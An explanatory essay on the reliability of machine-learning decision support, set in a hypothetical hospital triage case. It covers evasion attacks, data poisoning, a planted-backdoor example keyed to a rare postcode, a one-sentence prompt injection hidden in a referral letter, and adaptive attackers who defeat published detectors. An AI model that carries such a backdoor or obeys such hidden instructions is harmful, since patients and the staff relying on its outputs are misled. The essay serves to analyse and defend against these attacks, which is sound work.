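# Reliability of machine-learning decision support: what layers of defence can and cannot guarantee

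## What is high-stakes decision support, and what are its defence layers?

A decision-support system is software whose output (a score, label, ranking or written assessment) informs a decision made by a person or institution. Emergency departments use such systems to sort arriving patients, police forces use them to match a camera image against a file of photographs, and courts and benefit agencies use them to estimate risks or summarise case files. The stakes are high when a wrong decision can damage somebody's health, take away their liberty or kill them, though statutes define "high risk" in their own ways. All such systems produce some wrong outputs, so the organisations that run them add defence layers, which are technical or human checks before, inside or after the model that prevent, detect or limit wrong outputs.

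### Prediction, recommendation, decision

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's emergency department sees 100,000 patients a year, about 274 a day. It uses a machine-learning model, a program that engineers fit to past records instead of writing its rules by hand. For each arrival, the model uses the patient's age, vital signs and complaint to compute the probability that the patient needs a doctor at once. This probability is the prediction. A rule chosen by the hospital turns it into a recommendation, which the screen shows as "urgent" at 0.10 or above and "can wait" below that. The triage nurse then makes the decision.

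Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 patients really are urgent. The model puts 4,500 of them above the threshold and misses 500. It also marks 7,500 people as urgent who could have waited. That makes 8,000 wrong labels a year, or 92% accuracy. A program that marked everybody "can wait" would reach 95% and miss all 5,000 urgent patients, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

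Each step can go wrong without the others. A score of 0.04 can be a good prediction, in that four in a hundred such patients turn out to be urgent, and the patient at the desk can still be one of the four. A badly chosen threshold turns good predictions into bad recommendations, and a nurse can overrule a correct recommendation or follow a wrong one. The decision also affects the evidence. If doctors treat a patient at once and she recovers, her record may never show whether she would have been safe in the waiting room.

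Face matching has the same structure. The model computes how similar the camera image is to each photograph on file, a rule lists the candidates above some threshold, and an officer decides whether to investigate anyone. If the person in the image is not on file, the best match is a photograph of someone else.

Language models make the steps harder to separate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes predictive AI, which includes classifiers like the triage model, from generative AI, which produces text or images. When a language model drafts an assessment of a benefit claim, it combines the facts, the forecast and the recommendation in one piece of fluent prose, often with no score on which an agency could set a threshold. It may also produce a different text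 when run again on the same file. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives this variability as one reason why tests before release are not enough.

### Ordinary errors and attacks

An ordinary error is a wrong output that nobody caused on purpose. The US National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* describes a simple example that Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, gave at a workshop. A model uses medical records to classify patients as diabetic, anorexic or healthy. It works as long as new records come from the same distribution as the training records. Ambiguous records produce uncertain or wrong predictions, and the output may be random for some records that are unlike anything in the training data.

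A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model is used on and the cases engineers trained or tested it on. It can cause errors without an attack or any change to the model. For example, if a nearby children's clinic closes and its patients start coming to the hospital, a model trained on adults will flag a small child's normal heart rate as alarming.

An attack is a deliberate manipulation, and three main kinds matter here.

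An attacker can manipulate the input to a model, which specialists call evasion. Papernot explained that the method mirrors training. Let $L(\theta; x, y)$ be the model's error on input $x$ with true answer $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's internal parameters. Engineers train the model by computing how $L$ changes with $\theta$ and adjusting $\theta$ to reduce $L$. The attacker computes how $L$ changes with $x$ and adjusts $x$ to increase it. At the same workshop, Bo Li of the University of Illinois showed a stop sign with black and white rectangles stuck to it, which an object-recognition system labelled "Speed Limit 45" until the car was very close. To manipulate a language model, an attacker can hide an instruction in a referral letter, such as "rate this patient as urgent".

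An attacker can poison the training data by corrupting the examples from which the model learns. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a review of defences by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes large image collections that store web addresses instead of pictures. When one of the domains expires, an attacker can buy it and serve altered pictures to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards.

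A model with a *planted backdoor* behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. For example, a contractor might arrange for any record with one rare postcode to get a low urgency score. Tests on records without that postcode would not reveal the backdoor. This category overlaps with poisoning, which is one way to plant a backdoor. Li described an attacker who adds a feature to every training image of one class, which leads the model to assign any image with that feature to that class.

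Research on attacks and research on ordinary errors have developed mostly separately. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, explicitly exclude inaccuracy that isn't caused by an attacker. This division is sensible for research, but the nurse faces attacks and ordinary errors at the same time and usually cannot tell them apart.

### Reliability, robustness, security and trustworthiness

Engineers developed a vocabulary for discussing dependability before machine learning became common. In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defined dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" is important because it requires someone to supply grounds for that trust. Since every real system fails sometimes, the paper added a second definition as a criterion, under which a system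 is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

They define trust as accepted dependence, though the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. One measure of how far A trusts B is how little A has done to cope with B's failures. By this measure, a hospital that drops the nurse's check trusts its model more than before, whatever its staff feel about the model.

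*Reliability* is continuity of correct service. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses a fuller definition from an international standard, in which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The conditions matter because the triage model may be reliable for adults but useless for children.

*Robustness* has at least two meanings. Avižienis and colleagues define it as dependability with respect to external faults, and NIST defines it as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances. Much machine-learning research uses the word more narrowly, to mean that small changes in the input do not change the output, so a model can be robust in this sense and still be consistently wrong.

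*Security* is the absence of unauthorised access to, or handling of, the system's state. In this vocabulary, an attack is a malicious fault from outside, and it can do harm only where the system already has a vulnerability. A model that no outsider can access may still miss 500 urgent patients a year. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a trade-press report on a NIST workshop, likewise notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs.

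*Trustworthiness* is the broadest of the four. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides it into seven characteristics. The first, validity and reliability, is necessary for a system to count as trustworthy. The other six are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The framework lists "inaccurate but secure" as an undesirable combination. NIST is now revising the text, after the White House instructed it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change.

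### Where layered defence comes from

Defence in depth is the practice of protecting a system with several imperfect layers. The term was a military one before nuclear engineers adopted it for safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it as multiple independent and redundant layers, so that safety never depends on one layer alone, however strong it is. For example, the commission's 1980 fire-protection rule requires plants to prevent fires, to detect and extinguish those that start, and to ensure that a fire that isn't put out promptly cannot stop the reactor from shutting down safely. In a later guide, the commission asks operators to keep the barriers independent of one another and not to rely on staff training to make up for changes to the physical plant.

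The best-known picture of the idea is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason of the University of Manchester introduced in 1990. Each defence is a slice with holes that keep changing in size and position, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment. Some holes are active failures, such as a pilot's navigation error. Others are latent failures, such as two drugs in similar packaging that sit side by side in a pharmacy for months before somebody picks up the wrong one.

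Two things change when layered defence is applied to machine learning instead of reactors. Unlike a fire, an attacker searches for holes in the layers. The layers may also fail together, which Avižienis and colleagues call common-mode failure when similar errors are the cause.

### One patient, eight layers

A 58-year-old woman comes to the imaginary hospital with nausea and an aching jaw. She is having a heart attack, and nobody has tampered with anything.

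Engineers ran **data checks** before there was a model, looking for impossible values, wrong labels and signs of tampering. To counter poisoning, Brink and colleagues describe collecting data from varied sources at varied times, so that an attacker cannot predict which records will be used. They also describe causal unlearning, which removes groups of records to see whether a known misclassification goes away. The hospital's data passed even though they include few women with these symptoms, because a search for tampering cannot find records that nobody collected.

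**Hardened training** makes the model harder to mislead. In adversarial training, engineers add manipulated examples to the training data so that the model learns to cope with them, but as Brink and colleagues note, nobody knows every future manipulation. Other methods limit how much the output can change when the input changes, by enforcing $|f(x)-f(x')| \le K\,\|x-x'\|$ with a small constant $K$, where $f$ is the model and $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs. Neither approach adds data on patients missing from the training set.

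An **input detector** checks her record on arrival. One technique, feature squeezing, coarsens the input (for a picture, by reducing the colours and smoothing the pixels), runs the model on both the original and the coarsened version, and raises a flag if the two outputs differ much. Her readings are genuine and both versions give about the same score, so the detector correctly raises no flag.

The **model** computes 0.04. Some designs have several models vote here, so an attacker has to find an input that defeats all of them.

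An **uncertainty estimate** accompanies the score. Papernot stressed that it can only be an estimate, because nobody knows the true distribution of cases. He described a prototype that finds the training cases most similar to the new one at each stage of a neural network, and treats agreement among their labels as grounds for confidence. The woman's nearest neighbours are people with stomach upsets and toothache, almost all of whom could wait, so the estimated confidence is high.

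The **output rule** determines which outputs reach the nurse. Under this hospital's rule, the system abstains when uncertainty is high, meaning it shows no recommendation and passes the case on. In this case uncertainty is low, so the screen shows "can wait".

The **human reviewer** is a nurse with a full waiting room and a patient in no obvious distress. NIST's framework provides for human intervention where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. In those cases, the screen shows no sign that anything is wrong, and the nurse agrees with the recommendation.

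**Monitoring after deployment** follows testing. Rao and colleagues sort it into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), security (whether it withstands attacks and misuse), operations, human factors, compliance and large-scale impacts. If the system doesn't flag a patient and she collapses two hours later, the hospital logs a miss. If enough misses accumulate, engineers may retrain the model or lower the alert threshold, which helps later patients but not her.

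No layer malfunctioned. In Reason's model, every slice is a barrier against the same hazard, but these layers were not all designed to stop the same one. The input detector was not designed to catch a genuine record with a wrong score, so missing one was not a hole in Reason's sense.

### Four promises

Designers can make four kinds of promise about a layer. Here $x$ is the patient's record, $f(x)$ is the model's output, and $y$ is whether the case is actually urgent.

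1. *The detector flags an attack.* If somebody has manipulated $x$, a flag goes up with a stated probability. The promise does not cover records that nobody manipulated.
2. *The output is stable.* For every $x'$ within a stated distance of $x$, $f(x') = f(x)$. This compares the model with itself, and $y$ appears nowhere in it.
3. *The answer set covers the truth at a stated rate.* The system gives a set of possible answers $C(x)$, and $P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the designers allow. Now $y$ does appear, but the rate is an average over many patients.
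4. *The decision is right.* The nurse does what is best for this patient, given what the hospital can offer and what each kind of mistake would cost.

For the woman with the aching jaw, the first three can all hold while the fourth fails. There was no attack to flag, and her label would still be "can wait" if her pulse were two beats faster. A 95% coverage guarantee allows one miss in twenty, and she may be one of the misses. In this hospital, a system that gave every patient the single answer "can wait" would meet a 95% guarantee exactly, since 95,000 of the 100,000 patients can wait.

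The decision can also be right when the first two promises have failed. An attacker may lower the score of a patient who is plainly very ill, and the detector may miss the attack, but the nurse may see how ill he is and send him straight through.

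## Does detecting attacks make the decisions right?

Detecting attacks can correct only the decisions that attacks made wrong. A case may or may not have been attacked, and the decision can be right or wrong either way, so there are four kinds of case. The table shows how many of each the imaginary hospital would have in a year when attackers manipulate 100 of its 100,000 records. Suppose that 80 of those attacks produce a wrong label, that the nurse always follows the label on the screen, and that the hospital now has a slightly better model, which mislabels 5% of the patients whose records nobody manipulated.

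| | Decision right | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 20 | 80 |
| Not attacked | 94,905 | 4,995 |

An attack detector is meant to distinguish attacked cases from unattacked ones (the table's rows), but the hospital needs to know which decisions are wrong (the columns). The woman with the aching jaw is one of the 4,995 patients in the bottom right cell, whose decisions were wrong without any attack. They account for 98% of the wrong decisions. The 20 cases in the top left are failed attacks, and flagging them is correct but makes no difference to those patients' care.

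### The same detector in two different years

Suppose the hospital now installs a detector that catches 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of clean cases. 95% is a high estimate if the attackers know about the detector. Suppose also that a senior doctor re-examines every flagged case and always decides it correctly.

The detector flags 95 of the 100 attacked records, including 76 of the 80 that would have led to a wrong decision. It also flags 999 clean records, so fewer than one flag in ten is a real attack. The doctor corrects the 76, along with about 50 flagged clean records that would have got a wrong label through ordinary error. That leaves 4 successful attacks and about 4,945 ordinary errors, so wrong decisions fall from 5,075 to about 4,949, or by 2.5%.

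About two fifths of this small benefit comes from false alarms that by chance flagged ordinary errors. If the hospital had sent the same doctor 1,094 randomly chosen patients, she would have corrected about 56 wrong decisions, compared with 126 with the detector. Engineers could have achieved the same benefit as the detector by cutting the model's ordinary error rate from 5% to 4.87%.

In another year, with the same model, detector and doctor, attackers manipulate 20,000 records and again succeed four times out of five.

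| | 100 attacked cases | 20,000 attacked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without the detector | 5,075 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions with the detector | 4,949 | 4,760 |
| Reduction | 2.5% | 76% |
| Flags raised | 1,094 | 19,800 |
| Share of flags that are real attacks | 9% | 96% |

The difference comes from one quantity. Let $w$ be the share of wrong decisions that attacks cause, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector catches, and $a$ its false-alarm rate. If the detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often, and its false alarms fall equally often on right and wrong decisions, the fraction of wrong decisions that it removes is

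$$w\,d + (1-w)\,a.$$

The share of wrong decisions caused by attacks, $w$, is 1.6% in the first year and 80% in the second. Improving the detector barely helps in the first year, because even one that caught every attack without false alarms would leave all 4,995 ordinary errors. At these error rates, attacks cause half of the wrong decisions once attackers reach about 5,900 of the 100,000 cases.

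This count gives every wrong decision equal weight, although wrong decisions usually aren't equally harmful. Many ordinary triage errors send someone to a doctor sooner than necessary, whereas an attacker chooses the victim and the direction of the error. The 80 successful attacks would match the total harm from ordinary errors if each attack were about 62 times as harmful as one such error. Detection therefore matters when attacks are common or much more harmful than ordinary errors.

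### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many detectors look for unusual inputs instead of attacks, in the hope of catching ordinary errors as well, an approach called out-of-distribution detection. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines it as finding test cases that come from a different distribution than the training data, and notes that most work concentrates on changes of meaning, as when an input shows an object of a class missing from the training data. The other main kind of change affects how inputs look but not the right answer, as when a hospital buys a new scanner.

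In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version for a system that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They measured four properties of every training image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and recorded the range that contained nearly all the values for each property. The monitor flags a new picture if any of its four values is outside the range for that property.

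Such a detector would catch a picture taken in thick fog. It would probably miss a subtle attack, because imperceptible changes to the picture leave all four values nearly the same. Dario and colleagues class attacks among the errors on familiar-looking inputs. They recommend separate monitors to check whether the aircraft is where the designers meant the system to work, whether the picture resembles the training data, and whether the model's internal signals look the way they do when it is right.

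The third condition is closest to what an institution wants to know. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give it a definition. If $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$, the *scope* of a model $f$ is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

the set of inputs that the model gets right. A perfect error monitor rejects everything outside this set and nothing inside it. A perfect detector of unusual inputs instead rejects everything outside the training distribution, so it lets through familiar inputs that the model misjudges and throws away unusual ones that it judges correctly.

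It is also hard to say when an input counts as unusual. In one illustration, a network classifies small photographs with 93.7% accuracy. As the pictures get brighter in steps, accuracy falls to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, a detector could reasonably flag every picture as unusual, but about four in five of the answers it rejected would be correct.

The study paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unusual images: three with new classes of object, three with distortions such as blur, and three with attacks. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios. Because it was known which images were unusual, the study could simulate a perfect detector, one that flagged every unusual image and no others, and count the model errors it missed. With new classes of object, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The detector missed more errors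 when the unusual images were distorted or attacked, and in those tests it also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% figure probably makes detection look more effective than it is, because it depends on how many unusual inputs the test contains. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 100,000 patients have conditions missing from the training data, and the model is wrong about all of them and about 5% of the other 99,000. A perfect detector of unusual inputs would catch 1,000 of the 5,950 errors, or 17%.

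Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the measure used, so a buyer who reads only the scores for unusual inputs may pick the wrong product. One easy improvement was to fit the monitor without the training images that the network gets wrong. This raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision.

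### Do these detectors even find unusual inputs?

Guérin's group assumed a perfect detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the popular methods are far from perfect, for a reason that better engineering won't fix. These methods reuse a classifier trained only on normal data. Some check whether the input's features, the internal measurements that the network computes, are far from those of the training examples. Others check whether the network is unsure which label to give. Neither check establishes whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane happens to have the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

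In one experiment, a network learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. A standard distance-based detector had a 0.537 probability of ranking a random dog image as stranger than a random image from the three training classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

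The problem persists in larger systems. The researchers tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set each detector to accept 95% of normal images. On average, the detectors based on the network's uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of the unusual images. To find out how well any feature-based detector could do, the researchers also trained a classifier on both normal and unusual images, an advantage no detector has in real use. Even with features from the largest model they used, pre-trained on internet-scale data, this classifier had more than 5% error on a hard set of unusual images.

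The obvious fixes also have problems. Training the network to be unsure about unusual examples improved detection on most benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on ordinary images whose appearance had changed. That is a serious drawback for a hospital that mainly wants its model to keep working after it buys a new scanner. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the unusual training examples resembled the ones that turned up later.

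Li and colleagues found that uncertainty-based methods score only about 0.6 at telling unusual photographs from normal ones that contain several objects, because those ambiguous pictures also make a network uncertain. They count this as a failure, which it is for novelty detection, but a triage nurse would want to know about an ambiguous record whether or not it was unusual. The result is therefore weaker evidence against using these methods to predict errors. The methods fail on the dogs for either purpose, since the network has no label for them and its features give no warning.

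Later work mostly supports treating the two tasks separately. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods tuned to find unusual inputs were generally worse at finding the model's mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), Li, Sha and colleagues give each input two scores, one for familiarity and one for confidence in the label, and accept an answer only if both are high enough. The familiarity score helped clearly when the unusual inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar to it.

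So these detectors may be useful mainly for keeping out inputs of entirely the wrong kind. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that hospitals take medical images with dedicated devices under standard conditions, so telling a photograph of the back of the eye from some other picture may be fairly easy. Subtler shifts are harder to detect. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark that covers tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans, compared 24 methods on 14 datasets and concluded that the best methods for everyday photographs are likely to be a poor choice for medical images. A hospital would therefore have to test a detector on its own kind of data.

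### What happens after a flag

The calculation above assumed that a doctor is always available and always right. In practice, flagging a case helps only if the decision that follows is better than the model's answer.

The simplest response is rejection, in which the system abstains. Dario and colleagues evaluate monitors by the dangerous cases they filter out, the dangerous cases they let through, and the safe cases they reject by mistake, which they call the availability cost. In the hospital's quiet year, the detector filters out 126 dangerous cases, lets 4,949 through, and rejects 968 safe ones. It therefore holds up nearly eight patients with correct labels for each wrong label it stops.

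Rejecting an input doesn't remove the need for a decision. The camera system for landing works over roughly the last three nautical miles before the runway, which an aircraft flying at 140 knots covers in about 75 seconds. If a monitor rejects the pictures during that time, the crew must get their position from another source or break off the landing. Likewise, a patient without a recommendation still needs a place in the queue, and if other patients are seen first, the hospital has in effect decided that she can wait.

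The hospital could instead treat every flagged patient as urgent. This is manageable with three flags a day, as in the quiet year. But with 54 a day, as in the year of 20,000 attacks, the flagged patients would crowd out people who really are urgent. Anybody who worked out how to set off the detector could also use it to be seen sooner.

Repair means restoring a usable input and running the model again. A nurse can retake a patient's blood pressure, or a clerk can delete a suspicious instruction from a referral letter. This can undo an attack if staff can find what the attacker changed. It doesn't help the woman with the aching jaw, because her readings were genuine.

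A second opinion can correct both attacks and ordinary errors, but it reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer is wrong less often than the model on the flagged cases. In the quiet year, the model mislabelled 126 of the 1,094 flagged cases, or 11.5%. If the senior doctor gets more than 11.5% of them wrong, the hospital makes more wrong decisions than it would without the detector. In the year of 20,000 attacks, she could be wrong about three quarters of the flagged cases and still do slightly better than the model, so a reviewer who would add errors in the quiet year could prevent many in this one.

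The main reason to delay a decision is to allow time for a repair or a second opinion. An agency can hold a doubtful benefit claim for a few days while somebody phones the claimant, though this is hard on a claimant whose rent is due. An emergency department can't wait that long to decide how to treat a suspected heart attack.

### How many applications need an attack-resistant model?

An institution can also make the model itself harder to fool, but Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most real applications have no immediate need to do so. Training a resistant model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary cases.

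They compare the expected cost of errors under each model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $z$ the accuracy that the resistant model gives up, $p$ the share of cases that are attacks, and $c_n$ and $c_a$ the costs of an ordinary error and of a successful attack. The two models are equally good when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z).$$

The left side is calculated as if every attack on the normal model succeeds, and the right side as if attacks don't change the resistant model's error rate. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to $z = Ap$. With a normal model that is 95% accurate and attacks on 1% of cases, the resistant model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. For the hospital in its quiet year, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is less than a tenth of a percentage point. With 20,000 attacks, it is 19 points.

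Both assumptions favour the resistant model, and the equation leaves out the cost of training, so the argument is strong for a given $p$. It is more sensitive to the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error. If the attack costs ten times as much, then under the same equation the resistant model in the 1% example can give up 8.7 points instead of 0.95. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudulent borrower moves the money to a country that won't return it.

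The paper's case for a low $p$ is that attackers usually have an easier option. An intruder who can get into a hospital's systems to alter a scan pixel by pixel could just change the diagnosis in the medical record. Attackers with only partial knowledge of a model also do much worse. In one set of experiments the paper cites, they succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. The paper concludes that manipulated inputs from attackers with limited knowledge are the realistic threat, and that poisoned training data is an unlikely one for the average company.

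The paper also examines eight supposedly real-world cases, and in most of them finds a cheaper remedy outside the model. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The paper proposes registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys. An antivirus product was an exception. Attackers could take the software apart at home, find the text strings that it treated as signs of a harmless file, and paste them into malware. There, a more resistant model was one of the few workable remedies.

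The main objection is that $p$ isn't fixed for a given application, because attackers respond to rewards. Raff and colleagues make this point themselves in the last part of their paper. They name governments and banks as special risks, governments because hostile states have the resources to try many routes at once, and banks because the potential reward is high. They suggest that hospitals have seen few such attacks because criminals currently do better with ransomware. But they expect that as companies close off the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest one left. For this reason, they want every company to include resistance to these attacks in its long-term plan, and they recommend that high-value targets start by listing their models and the plausible attacks on each.

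This reply seems right, and it weakens the argument most for the institutions discussed here. A benefit claimant or a suspect in a police search has a personal stake in the output, unlike most people whose data pass through a company's models. Attacks may also be getting easier. Most of the paper's examples require some technical skill, but hiding an instruction in a letter that a language model will read takes one sentence. None of this shows that a resistant model is the best response. The tax office faced a very motivated attacker, and in-person registration would probably still have helped more than a better face matcher.

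An institution needs to keep measuring its attack rate, $p$. Raff and colleagues recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of predictions, which gives a probable upper limit on $p$. If 300 random checks find no attack, and the checkers would have recognised one, the hospital can be about 95% confident that attackers reach fewer than 1% of its cases. This limit applies only to the period sampled. If an insurer later starts paying the hospital according to the same urgency score, attackers have more to gain from manipulating the score, and the hospital has to measure again.

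## Can a detector withstand an attacker who knows about it?

The imaginary hospital's detector caught 95% of attacks. Figures like that usually come from tests on known attacks, designed without that detector in mind. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs attacks to evade it, and the share of these attacks that a detector catches can be far lower.

### Two rounds of re-testing

In 2017 the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published adaptive tests of ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and bypassed all ten. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and others re-tested a newer group of defences. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, reports that many published detectors failed completely in these two sets of tests. He mainly blames how their designers tested them. The vast majority tried a fixed list of attacks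 and concluded that the detector would stop every attack. Some also tried adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones.

Newer detectors do better, at least in their designers' tests. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested theirs against 13 standard attacks on small photographs. It distinguished attacked images from clean ones with more than 95% accuracy for 12 of the attacks and 85.7% for the other, a blur. Feature squeezing, described earlier for the hospital's input detector, scored between 50% and 88.5% on the same attacks. When the team attacked its own detector adaptively, on three collections of small images, accuracy fell modestly, to between 84% and 90%. But this attacker lacked a secret key that the detector uses. After the two rounds of re-testing, it seems wise to wait until someone with a reason to break the detector has tried.

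### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's 2022 paper proves that anyone with a very good detector could use it to build a classifier that resists attacks. Researchers have struggled for years to build such classifiers, so the early detectors probably failed because the task is hard, and not only because nobody had found the right design.

Let $d(x,\hat{x})$ measure how far a manipulated input $\hat{x}$ is from the original $x$, and let $y$ be the true label of $x$. A detector $f$ is here a model that outputs either a label or $\bot$, which means that it rejects the input. It is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if

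$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat{x})\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon.$$

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. A classifier cannot reject, so it is robust at a given distance only if it outputs $y$ for every input within that distance.

Tramèr starts from a detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on some share of inputs. He constructs from it a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on at least the same share. When the classifier receives $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

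1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search the inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts. Call it $x'$, and output the detector's label for $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take an $x$ on which the detector is robust, and an attacker who moves it to some $\hat{x}$ at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If the detector gives $\hat{x}$ a label, that label is $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search in step 2 cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find some other $x'$ first. But by the triangle inequality,

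$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

so $x'$ is also within the distance at which the detector never gives a wrong label, and the classifier again outputs $y$. It never has to guess unless the detector was not robust on $x$ to begin with.

Suppose an attacker can change only the pulse in a triage record, and the detector is robust at ten beats. The true pulse is 88 and the attacker enters 84. The detector rejects the record, so the classifier searches from 79 to 89. It may find a record the detector accepts at 80 before it gets to 88, but 80 is only eight beats from the true value, so the detector's label there must be correct.

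Engineers use the same reasoning in error-correcting codes. Suppose a code has two valid words, 11111 for "yes" and 00000 for "no". If noise flips one to four digits, the receiver can detect the error, because only flipping all five turns one valid word into the other. If noise flips at most two, the receiver can also recover the message by choosing the nearest valid word. A code that detects four errors therefore corrects two. If three digits flip and 11111 arrives as 00011, the receiver still detects the error, but the nearest valid word is 00000, which is wrong. In Tramèr's proof, genuine inputs correspond to valid words and manipulated inputs to garbled ones.

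Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector answers only when the classifier gives the same label to every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of the received one. If $x$ and $\hat{x}$ are $\varepsilon$ apart, the point halfway between them is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so the detector could give $\hat{x}$ a wrong label only if the classifier were wrong at the halfway point. However, this detector also rejects every genuine input on which the classifier isn't robust. Computing time aside, the option to reject therefore only doubles the distance that a defence can cover.

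### What 14 detectors implied

The theorem converts a claim about a detector into one about a classifier, which researchers can compare with a longer record of results. Tramèr illustrates this with two invented defences for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The first is a classifier that gets 90% of images right even if an attacker changes every colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. Experts would immediately doubt this claim because the best classifier at the time achieved about 79%. The second is a detector that achieves 90% against changes of up to 8 steps. By the theorem, this claim implies the first, although it sounds more modest because detection is reputed to be easier.

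He then examined 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier better than any known. One detector's reported 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best real classifier had 30%. The results for feature squeezing implied a classifier with 67% robust accuracy on ImageNet, where the best real classifier had 54%.

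Most of the detector papers reported only false alarms and missed attacks, so Tramèr used the bound

$$\text{robust error} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{ordinary error rate}.$$

For one detector, these error rates were 20%, 19% and 5%. They add up to 44%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The sum counts some inputs twice, so the designers may have been claiming a higher figure. The best classifier at half the distance had a robust accuracy of 10%.

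Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, and most were, though the margins vary. In the closest case, the detector implied 7% where the best classifier had 5%. At the other end, a detector for handwritten digits implied 74% where the best classifier had 0%. Its designers claimed that it withstood changes larger than the average distance between a picture of one digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can replace one digit with another, so no detector could do what they claimed.

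Tramèr read designers' results on fixed attacks as claims about the worst possible attack. A careful designer would not claim that much, and some designers might object that they never did. But a hospital that buys a detector to stop attackers is relying on that stronger claim.

### Why the slowness matters

The classifier that Tramèr constructs would take too much computation for anyone to run. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If the search in step 2 tried only two values for each, the number of pictures to check would have 925 digits. When the detector is a neural network, no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an acceptable picture. So a hospital couldn't use this construction to turn an excellent detector into an excellent triage model.

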